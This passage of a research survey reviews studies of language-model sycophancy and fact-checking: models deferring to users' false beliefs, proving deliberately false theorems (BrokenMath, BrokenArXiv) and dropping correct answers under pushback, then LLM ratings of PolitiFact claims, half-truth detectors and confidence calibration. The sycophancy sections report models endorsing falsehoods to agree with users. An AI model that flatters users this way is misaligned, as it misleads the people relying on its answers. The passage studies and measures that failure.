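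Shapira and colleagues then told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief affected the models' answers about as much as when the user could read them. The researchers take this as evidence that the models are updating on what they read, and giving an unsupported opinion too much weight, rather than seeking approval. However, the test can't rule out that training on human ratings taught the models a general habit of agreeing with users, which might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

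The two explanations have different implications for remedies. If deference to users is part of a general readiness to take in new information, reducing it could make a model worse at accepting good corrections. To check this, the researchers added questions that the models had got wrong, making up half of the set, and this time had the user or source suggest the right answer. The next table shows how often two of the models adopted the suggestion.

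| Who made the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A source described as reliable | 27% | 98% |

Half of the suggestions were correct, so these rates only set limits on how often each model accepted false claims. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 56% of the user's wrong answers, and Opus 5 can't have accepted more than 42%. Opus 5 was firmer, but it must also have rejected at least 46% of the correct answers that came from reliable sources.

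Prompts telling models not to defer to the user had a similar drawback, as they also made models less responsive to reliable sources. The researchers then tried a more direct intervention on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of each model's billions of weights (the numbers it learned in training), they set to zero the 1,000 that contributed most to deference to the user. Both models then deferred less, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with outside sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to depend only partly on the same weights.

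### Agreement when the model is unsure

A model that is guessing has less reason to hold its ground. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times. If $p(a)$ is the share of runs in which the model chose answer $a$, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

This measure is 0 when the model gives the same answer every time and 1 when it splits evenly between two answers. The researchers then had the user suggest a new answer that was always wrong, and asked the model to keep its choice or switch.

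| Questions | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied | Average of seven models, same answer | Average of seven, answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

The percentages are the shares of questions on which models switched. Models switched more often when they were unsure, but they also switched on questions they had answered identically every time. Based on these figures, about 70% of GPT-5.4's switches in economics came from questions it had answered with full consistency, compared with about 40% in business. The share of switches that uncertainty explains therefore varies by subject.

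Guo and colleagues call switching from a fully consistent answer "pure sycophancy", but that label is open to two objections. Consistency is only a rough sign of knowledge, because a model can give the same wrong answer 100 times, and the researchers didn't separate right first answers from wrong ones. And if Shapira and colleagues are right, a model could switch because it gives the user's statement too much weight as evidence, without any tendency to please the user.

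The dispute is partly about terminology. Both studies agree that a user's bare assertion shouldn't overturn an answer the model has good grounds for, and that counting every endorsement of a false claim as sycophancy overstates how much sycophancy there is. They don't settle how far a model should move toward the user's claim when its own grounds are weak, since a user who names a date for Curie's prize, for example, might well have looked it up.

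### Measuring degrees of agreement

The figures so far only count changes from one answer to another. A model that moves from "no, it was 1911" to "1921 sounds plausible" has shifted a long way without fully agreeing. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures such shifts. It uses 349 propositions, many of them contested. Language models wrote 32 prompts about each, some as if from sceptical users and some as if from convinced ones.

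Other models then estimated two probabilities for each exchange: how likely the user seemed to think the proposition was ($v$), and how likely the reply made it sound ($c$). The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, since a model should respond to that. For each proposition they fitted the line

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

The Pander Score is the average of $\beta$ across propositions, times 100. At a score of 0, the reply doesn't depend on the user's view. Suppose a model with a score of 28 would put a claim at 50% for a neutral user. Its replies would suggest about 40% to a user who seems 20% sure of the claim and about 60% to one who seems 80% sure. At a score of 70, the replies would suggest about 27% and 73% to the same two users.

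The next table gives August 2026 scores for ordinary conversation and for instructions, where the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study scored higher on instructions, which fits the earlier finding that demands for a report drew fewer corrections than neutral questions. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, so that writing one-sided debating points on request wouldn't count against a model. The size of the scores is less certain than the ranking, because every instruction score was 6 to 34 points higher when one judging model was used alone than when the other was.

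One of their examples resembles an altered claim. A user asked for signage that included an overstated number from a disputed health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the number and endorsed it, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signage with a figure that the research supports. This is a single, hand-picked case, and the score doesn't measure such corrections. For example, a model that told every user that 1921 was right would score 0, because its answer wouldn't depend on what the user believed.

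### Theorems altered to be false

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) ran a more direct test, asking models to prove 501 false but plausible theorems. GPT-5 mini drafted the theorems by altering problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refined or discarded each draft.

Some of the changes are as small as the wrong year in the Curie sentence. In one problem, the original task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered task is to prove that it has none. Other changes are larger, such as replacing "find all functions" with a claim that a particular kind of function exists.

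A judging model sorted the replies into four groups, which roughly match the possible responses to an altered claim:

- "Ideal" replies disprove the false theorem and recover the original, much like flagging.
- "Detected" replies say that the theorem is false but don't recover the original, which is closer to whole-claim rejection.
- "Corrected" replies recover the original theorem without disproving the false one, so the user may not notice the change.
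- "Sycophant" replies offer a proof of the false theorem, which is whole-claim acceptance.

The table shows how often five of the eleven models did the last of these. The second and third columns cover only the 318 problems that originally asked for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the unaltered version.

| Model | All 501 theorems | Proof problems, original solved | Proof problems, original not solved |
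|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.5% | 20.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.1% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.5% | 41.1% | 43.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.0% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.1% | 57.3% | 70.5% |

Most models accepted far more false theorems when they couldn't solve the original, so lack of ability explains much of this acceptance. But GPT-5 still offered proofs for about a fifth of the false theorems whose originals it could prove. "Corrected" replies were rare for every model except Grok 4 Fast. GPT-OSS 120B recovered and solved the original more often than GPT-5 did, but it also accepted more false theorems.

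Petrov and colleagues argue that this is sycophancy rather than false belief. They asked Qwen3 4B to prove the opposite of each false theorem, and it tried to in 97.7% of cases. This shows that the model attempts the proof it is asked for, but not that it can tell which statement is true. A model that could not tell might do the same.

In another of their experiments, they made it look as though the model itself had produced the false theorem, then asked it for a proof. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did about as well as before, but the weaker models accepted false theorems more often, by up to 15.6 points. The user had expressed no prior belief in the theorem, so a tendency to build on whatever is already in the conversation explains this result better than flattery does.

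Models accepted fewer false theorems when asked to check each theorem before proving it. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, with its acceptance rate falling by about 34 percentage points. Training Qwen3 4B on examples of good replies had a smaller effect, reducing its acceptance rate from 55.5% to 50.9%.

### Much better scores from newer models

The *BrokenMath* results come from 2025 models. *Beyond Benchmarks: MathArena as an Evaluation Platform for Mathematics with LLMs* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results from its successor, BrokenArXiv, which uses statements from recent research papers. When BrokenArXiv began in early 2026, models regularly produced supposed proofs of false statements. Its first editions used altered versions of true results, much as *BrokenMath* had, and GPT-6 Astra now scores close to full marks on those editions.

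On those editions, a model got full marks whether it said the statement was false or only that it couldn't find a proof. Since August 2026, a model has scored 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for correcting the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting failure or correcting the statement openly, and 3 for saying explicitly that the statement is false. On the August edition, GPT-6 Astra claimed no false proofs in 168 responses. It called the statement false in 77 of them (46%) and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91.

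| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.3% | 82.7% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.3% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.2% | 49.7% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 46.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

These scores are shares of the available points, so a model that always answered "I can't prove this" would get 66.7%. A higher score requires explicit rejections. If $S$ is the score as a fraction, the model must have called a fraction of at least $3S - 2$ of the statements false. For GPT-6.1 Sol, that means at least 59% in August and 41% in October. Gemini 4 Argon scored below 66.7%, and at least 40% of its October responses must have earned 0 or 1 point.

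Instead of altering true statements, the newer editions use conjectures and predictions that a recent paper has refuted. Missing that such a claim is false is more forgivable than missing a wrong date, since experts may have believed it until that paper appeared. Because every statement is false, a model that rejected everything would get full marks. The results show that the best models have largely stopped inventing proofs, but they don't show how often models reject true statements.

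### What carries over to partly correct claims

Outside mathematics, most experiments test answers that are wholly wrong. Shapira and colleagues accepted only the letter of an option as a reply, and the Chinese models had to choose from three words. Neither format allows a reply such as "you're right about both prizes, but the second was in 1911". Applying these results to claims with one altered detail is therefore an inference, and there are reasons to expect models to do either better or worse on such claims.

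An altered claim is usually plausible, and Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave way more often to plausible suggestions than to random ones. That would make models less likely to correct users who are nearly right. But a model that is free to write a sentence can agree with most of what the user said and still correct the wrong detail. If models avoid corrections because they avoid contradicting people, a mostly correct claim should be easier for them to correct than one that is wholly wrong. The results of these studies don't show which prediction is right.

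Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) come closer to including such claims in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They count agreement as a fault only when the claim calls for correction, and their grading scheme has a "partially valid" label. But they define a partially valid claim as one that contains truth and omits an important qualification, which makes it a half-truth by omission. Their set of 3,298 test messages also has no category for partly valid claims. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, so a model with stored information about a user may be somewhat more likely to accept that user's mistakes.

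The grading rule for messages with several claims would suit the Curie sentence. The grader judges each claim separately, and the worst judgement determines the result. A reply that confirmed the physics prize would count as a failure if it left the year 1921 uncorrected, but not if it corrected the year.

The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) are less suited to such replies. They have the grader label each reply as sycophancy, rejection or neither. If a reply both agrees and corrects, the grader must decide which is dominant, and a reply that opens with "You are right" often counts as sycophancy even if it then explains the error. That is reasonable for a wholly false claim, because the opening misleads. But when only one detail has been altered, a reply like "You're right that she won twice, but the second prize was in 1911"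 correctly flags the changed detail, and a grader following these instructions could still mark it as sycophantic.

### Giving up a correct flag

A model that has flagged a wrong year may still withdraw the correction when the user objects. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) designed conversations to test this. The user makes a plausible false claim, such as that Einstein failed mathematics as a child, the assistant corrects it, and the user pushes back. A judging model counts the next reply as sycophantic only if the assistant concedes that the user was right. A reply that "sources differ" wouldn't count, although it would leave the user without a clear correction.

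The closest measurements come from tests that challenge models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Shapira and colleagues challenged correct answers with "Are you sure?" and a statement that the user believed something else. All the main patterns held, including the greater influence of credible sources. How often a model gave way on a question after answering correlated only moderately (0.49) with how often it gave way when the belief was stated before it answered, so testing one is a poor substitute for testing the other.

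In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 switched to the user's wrong suggestion on between 7% and 20% of questions, depending on the subject. Some of its first answers were also wrong, so this is not exactly the rate at which it abandoned correct ones. User hints helped models repair faulty answers, but this result shows that following the user also reduces accuracy somewhat when the user is mistaken.

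## Comparison with professional fact-checkers' graded ratings

Most of the tests described so far use errors that researchers planted. Models can also be tested on real political claims, thousands of which professional fact-checkers have already rated. Most of this research uses PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Models working from memory usually miss the exact rating. They do much better when they can look up a published fact-check, but this measures their ability to find a verdict rather than to judge the claim themselves.

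### Ratings from memory

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024. The standard models rated about 12,000 claims. The models that reason at length or search the web cost more to run, so they rated only half of these (6,137). Scores on the two sets were very similar, and the figures here are for the smaller one. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "not enough information".

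These are the macro F1 scores for eight of the models. In the last column, the models also received summaries of six PolitiFact articles.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
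| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |

The smallest Llama model did no better than chance, since picking ratings at random would score about 0.16 on these claims. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact rating on 27% of claims, less than the 31% it would have matched by always answering "False", the most common rating. Some of the shortfall may come from "not enough information" answers, which can never match a PolitiFact rating.

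Reasoning raised the scores by only 0.06 on average, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.03 lower than the standard one. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones may do better. Exact matching is also a harsh standard, because it penalizes rating a "Mostly True" claim "True" as heavily as rating it "Pants on Fire".

### Looking up the verdict

The gain in the last column is large because a model could score well by copying PolitiFact's rating from the summaries it was given. GPT-3.5 had summarised PolitiFact's articles, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For every claim, a search program picked the six most similar summaries from a database of about 24,000, and 98% of the time these included the summary of the article about that claim.

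The results for each label fit this explanation. With both web search and the summaries, GPT-4o gave the same rating as PolitiFact for 96% of the "Mostly True" claims, 97% of the "Half True" ones and 93% of the "Mostly False" ones. These ratings take the most judgement, and a model that weighed the evidence for itself would be unlikely to match PolitiFact so closely. GPT-4o did worst on "Pants on Fire" claims, matching 64% of them, and it probably rated most of the rest "False".

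DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by their access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. That doesn't follow from this experiment, because the summaries given to the models included the verdicts. Supplying the same summaries without the verdicts would be a better test. The *NumPert* tests removed such giveaways, and GPT-5 rejected about a quarter of the unaltered true claims. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, an account for general readers from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls the added material "high-quality, curated evidence" and doesn't mention the verdicts.

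The gain shows that most of the models can recognise a claim that a fact-checker has already assessed, which is useful because politicians often repeat claims. Llama 3.2 3B couldn't do this reliably.

But a system like this could misjudge altered claims. For example, PolitiFact gave a "True" rating to the claim that government shutdowns in 2013 and 2018 each cost the US economy billions of dollars. If someone changed 2018 to 2016, the search program would probably still find the summary of the original claim, with "True" at the end. A model that copied the rating would then accept the altered claim, even though the fact-checker had never seen it. The experiment used only claims that PolitiFact had checked, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

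Web search raises a similar problem. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article about the claim in 46% of its answers, so part of its improvement with search probably came from reading the verdict. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, which may explain why search didn't help it.

The models also often misused "not enough information". DeVerna and colleagues counted this answer as correct when the search program had not found the matching summary, but the models often gave a rating anyway. When they did abstain, the program had often found the summary.

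### Two, three and five labels

Sahitaj and colleagues gave four Llama 3 models 17,856 claims by public figures, both without search results and with up to ten per claim. To keep the models from looking up the verdicts, they excluded well-known fact-checking sites and any result containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk".

They merged "Pants on Fire" into "False" to leave five labels, and then merged further to get three and two. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had these macro F1 scores:

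| Labels | Random guessing | No evidence | With search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Three | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Two | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Search results added no more than 0.04 in the study by Sahitaj and colleagues, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o in the study by DeVerna and colleagues. The studies used different models, and Sahitaj and colleagues supplied only short excerpts from an unrefined search. Still, the contrast suggests that much of GPT-4o's gain came from finding published fact-checks.

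Fewer labels make guessing easier, which accounts for only part of the improvement. With five labels, Llama got 19% of the way from random guessing to a perfect score, compared with 33% with three labels and 49% with two. It could often tell whether a claim was more right than wrong, but had much more trouble placing it on a finer scale.

Even that rough ability may not come from checking facts. The researchers trained ModernBERT, a much smaller model, on only the wording of the claims. It sorted about two-thirds of them correctly into two labels, close to Llama's 71% without evidence. Some kinds of statement are evidently more likely to be false, and a model can learn to recognise them. Recognising them wouldn't help with an altered claim, because changing a year or a name leaves almost all of the wording the same.

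*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports a much higher score for the same Llama model with the same three groups of ratings, an F1 of 91% on about 500 PolitiFact claims. Such a large gap seems unlikely to come from a different sample of claims, but it could come from different evidence, since a checker that can read PolitiFact's article can see the verdict.

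### Too suspicious or too neutral

A weak model may give most claims the same rating. When Llama 3.2 3B rated claims from memory, it labeled about seven in ten "Mostly False." It therefore found 78% of the claims that were "Mostly False," but only 17% of the claims it gave that label deserved it, and it correctly identified almost none of the "True" or "Half True" claims. Accuracy can also vary widely by label in larger models. In an earlier study that DeVerna and colleagues cite, it ranged from 10% on "True" claims to 47% on "Mostly True" ones.

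Newer models can also rate true claims as too misleading. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, GPT-5.4 mini correctly classified only about half of the true or mostly true claims. It scored each claim from 0 to 1 for how misleading it seemed. False claims averaged 0.91, but true ones averaged 0.73, and the researchers had to set a high cut-off of 0.86. The full-sized GPT-5.4 did slightly better, apparently classifying 91% of the false group and 66% of the true group correctly. The test included no "Half True" claims, so it doesn't show whether newer models have improved on the middle of the scale.

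Some suspicion is reasonable with this material, because PolitiFact chooses claims that a typical reader might doubt, and nine in ten of the claims in that test were false or mostly false. On ordinary text, the same suspicion would cause many more false alarms.

Other systems lean towards middle ratings. In *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models debated a claim while another model moderated and gave the verdict. Without special training, the moderators were biased towards neutral verdicts. This bias would help a model find half-true claims, but it would also cause the model to label many true and false claims half-true.

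### Rewording the prompt

A rating can also depend on how the user phrases the request. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 1,200 PolitiFact claims, 200 for each rating. Liu wrote 20 versions of the same instruction, half formal and half conversational.

The first measure was how close the models came to PolitiFact's rating. If a model's rating is $d$ steps away on the six-point scale, its score for that claim is

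$$1 - \frac{d}{5}.$$

GPT-4o mini's average score stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across all 20 wordings, and Llama's stayed between 0.692 and 0.721. Both averages varied little, but the scoring is lenient. A model that answered "Half True" to every claim would score 0.70, only slightly below Llama's overall average of 0.709.

The exact ratings changed much more. A model gave the same rating under two wordings for only 46% to 71% of the claims, depending on the pair. It matched PolitiFact's exact rating about 30% of the time.

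Liu describes the models as stable but wrong, because the level of agreement varied little from one pair of wordings to another. However, that level was modest, and rephrasing the question could change the rating for between 29% and 54% of the claims. The average over many claims is fairly dependable, but a single "half true" rating from one of these models is weak evidence about the claim.

Prompting a model with several wordings and taking its most common answer may help. This made the models much more consistent on another of Liu's tasks, sorting questions by the type of answer they call for, but it can't correct a mistake that a model makes with every wording. Both models are small and old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to phrasing.

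### Finding what a claim leaves out

A claim can get a middle rating from PolitiFact without containing a wrong detail, because PolitiFact mostly uses those ratings for claims that leave out context. Tang and colleagues built PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset of about 15,000 claims, to test whether models can detect half-truths that mislead by omission. They took the evidence from PolitiFact's articles and removed the paragraphs that explain the ruling.

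They also built TRACER, a system that re-examines the verdict of an ordinary checker. One of their examples is the claim "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." An ordinary checker called it true, because bills had risen. TRACER then works in three steps:

1. Align the evidence. A small trained model sorts the evidence into facts that the claim presents and facts that it leaves out. This claim leaves out that electricity rates rose faster under the previous president, George W. Bush.
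2. Infer the intent. A language model states the conclusion that the speaker wants people to draw, in this case that Obama's policies were to blame.
3. Estimate the effect of what is hidden. The system lists assumptions behind that conclusion and asks, for each one, whether the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were false. If it wouldn't, the system looks for omitted facts that support or contradict the assumption.

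The comparison with Bush weakened the case for blaming Obama, so TRACER changed the verdict to half-true.

TRACER raised the F1 score on half-true claims most when added to GPT-3.5 using HiSS, a method that checks a claim part by part. The score rose from 0.444 to 0.605. With GPT-4o mini reasoning step by step, it rose from 0.528 to 0.602.

| Checker | Half-true claims found | Half-true verdicts that were right |
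|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 38% | 54% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 67% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini with TRACER | 79% | 49% |

TRACER helped mainly by finding more of the half-true claims. About half of the half-true verdicts were still wrong, so a user couldn't safely treat that verdict as proof that a claim was misleading.

The researchers also added the parts of TRACER to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the speaker's intent raised the half-true score from 0.444 to 0.509, and listing the assumptions raised it to 0.612. Testing which assumptions mattered lowered it to 0.605 but raised macro F1 across all three labels from 0.617 to 0.657. This last step therefore helped mainly by preventing false alarms.

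TRACER only had to identify which missing facts mattered, because PolitiFact's journalists had already found them. It wouldn't have this help in ordinary use.

### Debating the missing context

In *Debating the Unspoken*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the task more realistic by having their system, RADAR, find its own evidence. It retrieves 20 passages from a collection of about 42,000 documents. A language model playing a "Politician" makes the strongest case for the claim, and another playing a "Scientist" looks for gaps and weak support. A third, the "Judge", decides when to stop the debate and gives the verdict.

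One test claim was that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had sold his 1996 Olympic medal to help Ukrainian children. He did sell it for that purpose, but in 2012, and the claim suggests he was responding to the war that began in 2022. A single model rated the claim true, as did a debate between a plain supporter and opponent. RADAR rated it half-true after the Scientist pointed out the timing.

Here are the F1 scores on half-true claims with GPT-4o mini. "Full evidence" means the material from PolitiFact's own article.

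| System | Full evidence | Retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR without debate | 0.511 | 0.415 |
| RADAR with debate | 0.611 | 0.565 |
| TRACER added to step-by-step reasoning | 0.602 | – |
| TRACER added to HiSS | 0.615 | – |

Debate helped RADAR most when it had to retrieve the evidence itself. When given full evidence, RADAR was no better than TRACER at identifying half-true claims, although it did better on false ones. Outside PolitiFact, it also performed poorly on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, with an F1 of only 0.238 for "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", the label closest to half-true.

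RADAR can also be too critical. The researchers report that the Scientist sometimes raises minor objections that cause a true claim to be rated half-true. With retrieved evidence, F1 on true claims was just 0.456. In a small test on 150 claims with Llama 3 8B, adding a third debater cut the score on true claims from 0.468 to 0.300. Looking harder for missing context therefore has much the same drawback as telling a model to look for false assumptions in questions.

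### Wrong details and the middle ratings

A model can match PolitiFact's rating without finding what is wrong with a claim. Suppose an editor rates the Curie sentence "Half True" because the date is wrong. A model that gives the same rating because the sentence doesn't mention Pierre Curie gets full credit despite missing the error. A model that corrects 1921 to 1911 but chooses "Mostly True" gets none. The scores in these studies are based only on ratings, so they are poor evidence of how often models flag an altered detail.

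Careful people can also disagree about neighbouring ratings, but none of these studies measures how often two professional fact-checkers would rate the same claim differently. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how far Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.35 on five labels falls below what a human could achieve. Confusing "True" with "False" is much more clearly wrong than confusing "Half True" with "Mostly True", which may be defensible.

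The closest evidence on altered claims comes from RADAR's errors. Tang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 claims that RADAR had misclassified. In 28 (56%), the error came from overlooking a limit stated in the claim, such as a date, a percentage range or a restriction to one group of people. Another 15 came from interpreting key terms inconsistently during the debate, and five from assigning responsibility to the wrong cause.

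The 56% is a share of the errors in a small sample, not the rate at which RADAR misses wrong details. The researchers designed RADAR to find what a claim leaves out, but its most common failure was to overlook something the claim stated. A checker that is good at finding missing context may still need a separate step that compares each date, number and name with the evidence.

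## Confidence, calibration and disagreement between models

A model that rates a claim can also give a confidence level, as in "mostly true, 90% sure". The confidence level is useful only if it is reliable, in which case a user can accept the high-confidence verdicts and check the others by hand.

### What calibration measures

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model rates 100 claims "mostly true", each with 90% confidence, and 60 of these verdicts match the reference, such as a professional fact-checker's rating. The model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

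To cover all levels of confidence, researchers sort a model's answers into bins, compare average confidence with the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|.$$

If the model also gives 100 verdicts with 60% confidence and gets 55 right, the gap in that bin is 5 points and the overall error is 0.175.

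A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell true claims from false ones. For example, when half the claims are true, a model that answers "50%" every time has a calibration error of zero. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a true claim gets a higher score than a false one. Random guessing would give a discrimination of 0.5.

When verdicts are graded, measured calibration depends on which ratings count as correct. In the first example, suppose the fact-checker chose a neighbouring rating, "true" or "half true", for 30 of the 40 claims that didn't match. If a neighbouring rating counts as correct, the model got 90 out of 100 right and is perfectly calibrated.

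### Probability of truth and degree of truth

A score of 0.5 on a scale from false to true can mean "I don't know" or "half of this is right". The first is a probability that the claim is true, and the second is the degree to which it is true. Averaging hides the difference. A model that sees an even chance of a claim being entirely true (1) or entirely false (0) expects a degree of truth of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5,$$

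the same as a model that is certain the claim is half right.

A model that has the correct date for Curie's chemistry prize should be almost certain that the sentence contains an error and still rate most of it as accurate. A model that lacks the date should be unsure whether there is an error. The first model should flag 1921 and the second should look up the date, but both could give the sentence the same middling score, which would hide this difference.

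Asking for a verdict and a separate confidence rating distinguishes a confident judgment that a claim is partly true ("mixed, 9 out of 10") from an uncertain judgment that it is true ("true, 5 out of 10").

### Five models on 997 claims

The fact-checking company Lenz gave each of 1,000 recent claims submitted by its users to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research for the August 2026 version of its *Beyond Benchmarks* study. All five models could search the web. For each claim, they gave a short justification, chose one of five labels defined in the prompt, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. There was no "can't tell" option, so a model could express doubt only through its confidence rating.

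The results cover the 997 claims for which Lenz obtained five usable verdicts. Claude Fable 5 did not return a usable verdict for 145 of the original claims, and verdicts from Claude Opus 4.8 were used for nearly all of those. About one in seven of the verdicts listed under Fable 5 therefore came from a different model.

The models all agreed on 37% of claims. They disagreed on the other 63%, and on 11% no three models chose the same label. Most disagreements were small, with verdicts no more than one step apart, such as "true" and "mostly true", in 400 of the 632 cases. On 23% of all claims, two models were at least two steps apart, and on 3% one model's verdict was "true" and another's was "false".

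The table shows how often each model used each label.

| Model | True | Mostly true | Mixed | Mostly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 26% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 18% |

Every model put between 60% and 73% of the claims on the true side of the scale and between 23% and 28% on the false side. They differed much more in how often they used the end labels. Gemini chose "true" or "false" for 83% of claims and Sonar for 43%.

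These habits account for a good deal of the disagreement. Gemini and Sonar chose the same label on 49% of claims, the lowest rate for any pair. Given how often each used the five labels, they couldn't have matched on more than about 59%, even if they had ranked the claims in exactly the same order. (That limit comes from adding up the smaller of their two shares for each label.)

### Why the middle labels split the models

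The models agreed much less often in the middle of the scale. The next table covers the 885 claims on which at least three models chose the same label.

| Majority verdict | Claims | All five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly true | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly false | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

The models agree less often on middle labels partly because a middle label has two neighbours that a model could choose instead, while "true" and "false" have only one each. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't fully explain the gap. Suppose that when the panel's verdict is "true", each model independently picks "true" 88% of the time and "mostly true" otherwise. All five would then agree in about 54% of the majorities for "true", which matches the observed rate. Doubling the share of other answers from 12% to 24%, to allow for a second neighbour, would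 still leave all five agreeing in about 28% of the majorities, far more than the 5% observed for "mostly true".

Gemini's use of the labels helps explain the remaining disagreement. It rated only about 70 claims "mostly true", so it must have given a different label to at least 50 of the 129 claims that most models rated "mostly true". Claims in the middle of the scale may also be harder to judge, but the study can't separate that from differences in how the models use the labels.

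Only 3% to 12% of verdicts were "mixed", but this doesn't show that the models overlooked partly false claims. Lenz had already rewritten its users' submissions as short, standardised claims, which probably left fewer parts that could be wrong separately. The verdict definitions also overlap. "Mostly true" allows minor caveats and "mostly false" allows "some basis in fact", so a claim with one wrong detail could fit either of those as well as "mixed". Reasoning may also have reduced the number of "mixed" verdicts, since it made several models less likely to give neutral replies to partly true health claims.

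One claim in the study, structured like the Curie sentence, was that the makers of the animated series *The Boondocks* had the PAL video standard in mind for the first season and NTSC for later ones. Grok rated it true, GPT-5.6 Sol mostly true, Claude mixed, and Gemini and Sonar false. Two models could have found the same error in one half of the claim and still chosen different labels. The study compares only labels, but Lenz has published the models' justifications, so other researchers could check how often models with different verdicts flagged the same detail.

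### High confidence, limited agreement

The models gave a confidence of 9 or 10 in 76% of their answers. They did so for 92% of "true" verdicts and 84% of "false" verdicts, but for only 46% to 55% of verdicts with each of the three middle labels. The lower confidence may reflect doubt about which label to choose rather than about the facts. For example, a model could be certain that Curie's second date is wrong but unsure whether to rate the claim "mostly true" or "mixed".

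Lenz has no reference verdicts for these claims, so its data can't show how well calibrated the models are. The disagreement does limit how accurate they can be, though. If each claim has one correct label, at most five answers can be right when all the models agree, four when one dissents, three when two dissent, and two when there is no majority. The highest possible share of correct answers is therefore

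$$\frac{5(365) + 4(246) + 3(274) + 2(112)}{5(997)} \approx 0.77.$$

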